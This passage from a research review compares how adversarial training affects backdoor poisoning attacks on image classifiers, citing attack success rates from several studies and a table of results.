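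Spatial adversarial training worked much better against the patch. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which distorts the patch. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.03%, while random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left it at 44.98%. Spatial training did poorly against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but ℓ∞ training at 4/255 cut that attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%.

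Gao and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the trigger. The labels may matter too, because in this experiment the patches were on correctly labelled images and the whole-image triggers were on mislabelled ones. If a mislabelled image is close to a correctly labelled one, a network can't fit both labels and resist small changes, so adversarial training works against the backdoor. Correctly labelled poison creates no such conflict, and when Weng and colleagues tried a watermark with correct labels, ℓ∞ training raised its success from 84.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.4% to 46.8% on ImageNet. An experiment that varied shape and labels separately could settle the question.

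*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also contradicts a general trade-off. In its tests, the backdoor succeeded every time on models trained normally but at most 5% of the time on models trained with PGD.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, changed the attack used in adversarial training. Instead of altered test images, their defence trains the network on poisons. Each training step goes roughly as follows:

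1. Divide a batch of images at random, with about three quarters as possible poisons and the rest as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poisons slightly, using a known poisoning attack, so that they would teach the network that wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

On CIFAR-10, this defence lowered the success rate of the gradient-matching attack in *Witches' Brew* from 90% to 0%. The attacker knew about the defence and designed the poisons using a model trained with it. There were only 20 trials, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

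The study also tested ordinary adversarial training against poisoned images that are correctly labelled and only slightly changed, in a setting where the user retrains only the last layer. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5%. This fits with the findings of Weng and colleagues because the two attacks work differently. These poisons depend on a small change having a large effect inside the network, which adversarial training prevents, while a sticker doesn't need that effect because it is already a large change.

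| Study | Attack | Training method | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Sticker, correct labels, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% | 90.0% → 79.3% |
| Weng and colleagues | Sticker, correct labels, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.9% → 65.4% | 72.4% → 55.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch, correct labels, CIFAR-10 | Spatial | 100% → 3.03% | 94.82% → 84.21% |
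| Gao and colleagues | Blended picture, wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 98.47% → 4.56% | 94.50% → 87.17% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Small changes, correct labels, CIFAR-10, last layer | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% → 5% | 91.97% → 77.80% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | The same | Training on poisons | 100% → 10% | 91.97% → 88.64% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Logo patch, CIFAR-10 | Pasting in pieces of other images | 79.68% → 25.62% | 91.67% → 91.15% |

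Training on poisons reduces accuracy much less than ordinary adversarial training does, but it isn't always the best choice. In the last-layer test, two methods that filter out suspicious training images stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy. These filters did not work against patches.

The last row is also weaker evidence for adversarial training than it seems, because the successful method pastes random pieces of other training images into each picture instead of searching for the worst patch. When Geiping and colleagues searched for the worst patch, the logo backdoor succeeded 79.86% of the time, the same as with no defence.

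Hardening a network can also affect other defences against backdoors. Weng and colleagues found that when networks were hardened, two methods for detecting poisoned images before training missed more of them, but a method for repairing the network afterwards worked better. The repair method reconstructs the likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark trigger to 39.3% in ordinary networks and to 1.2% in hardened ones. The ordinary networks were trained on mislabelled poisoned images and the hardened ones on correctly labelled poisoned images, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

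*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies from 2020 to 2024 that generally found that hardening a model against certain attacks "may" make it more vulnerable to backdoors. The evidence fits that cautious wording better than a claim of a universal trade-off. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine several kinds of adversarial training, as Gao and colleagues did with ℓ∞ and spatial changes. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, one blended trigger still succeeded 22.88% of the time.
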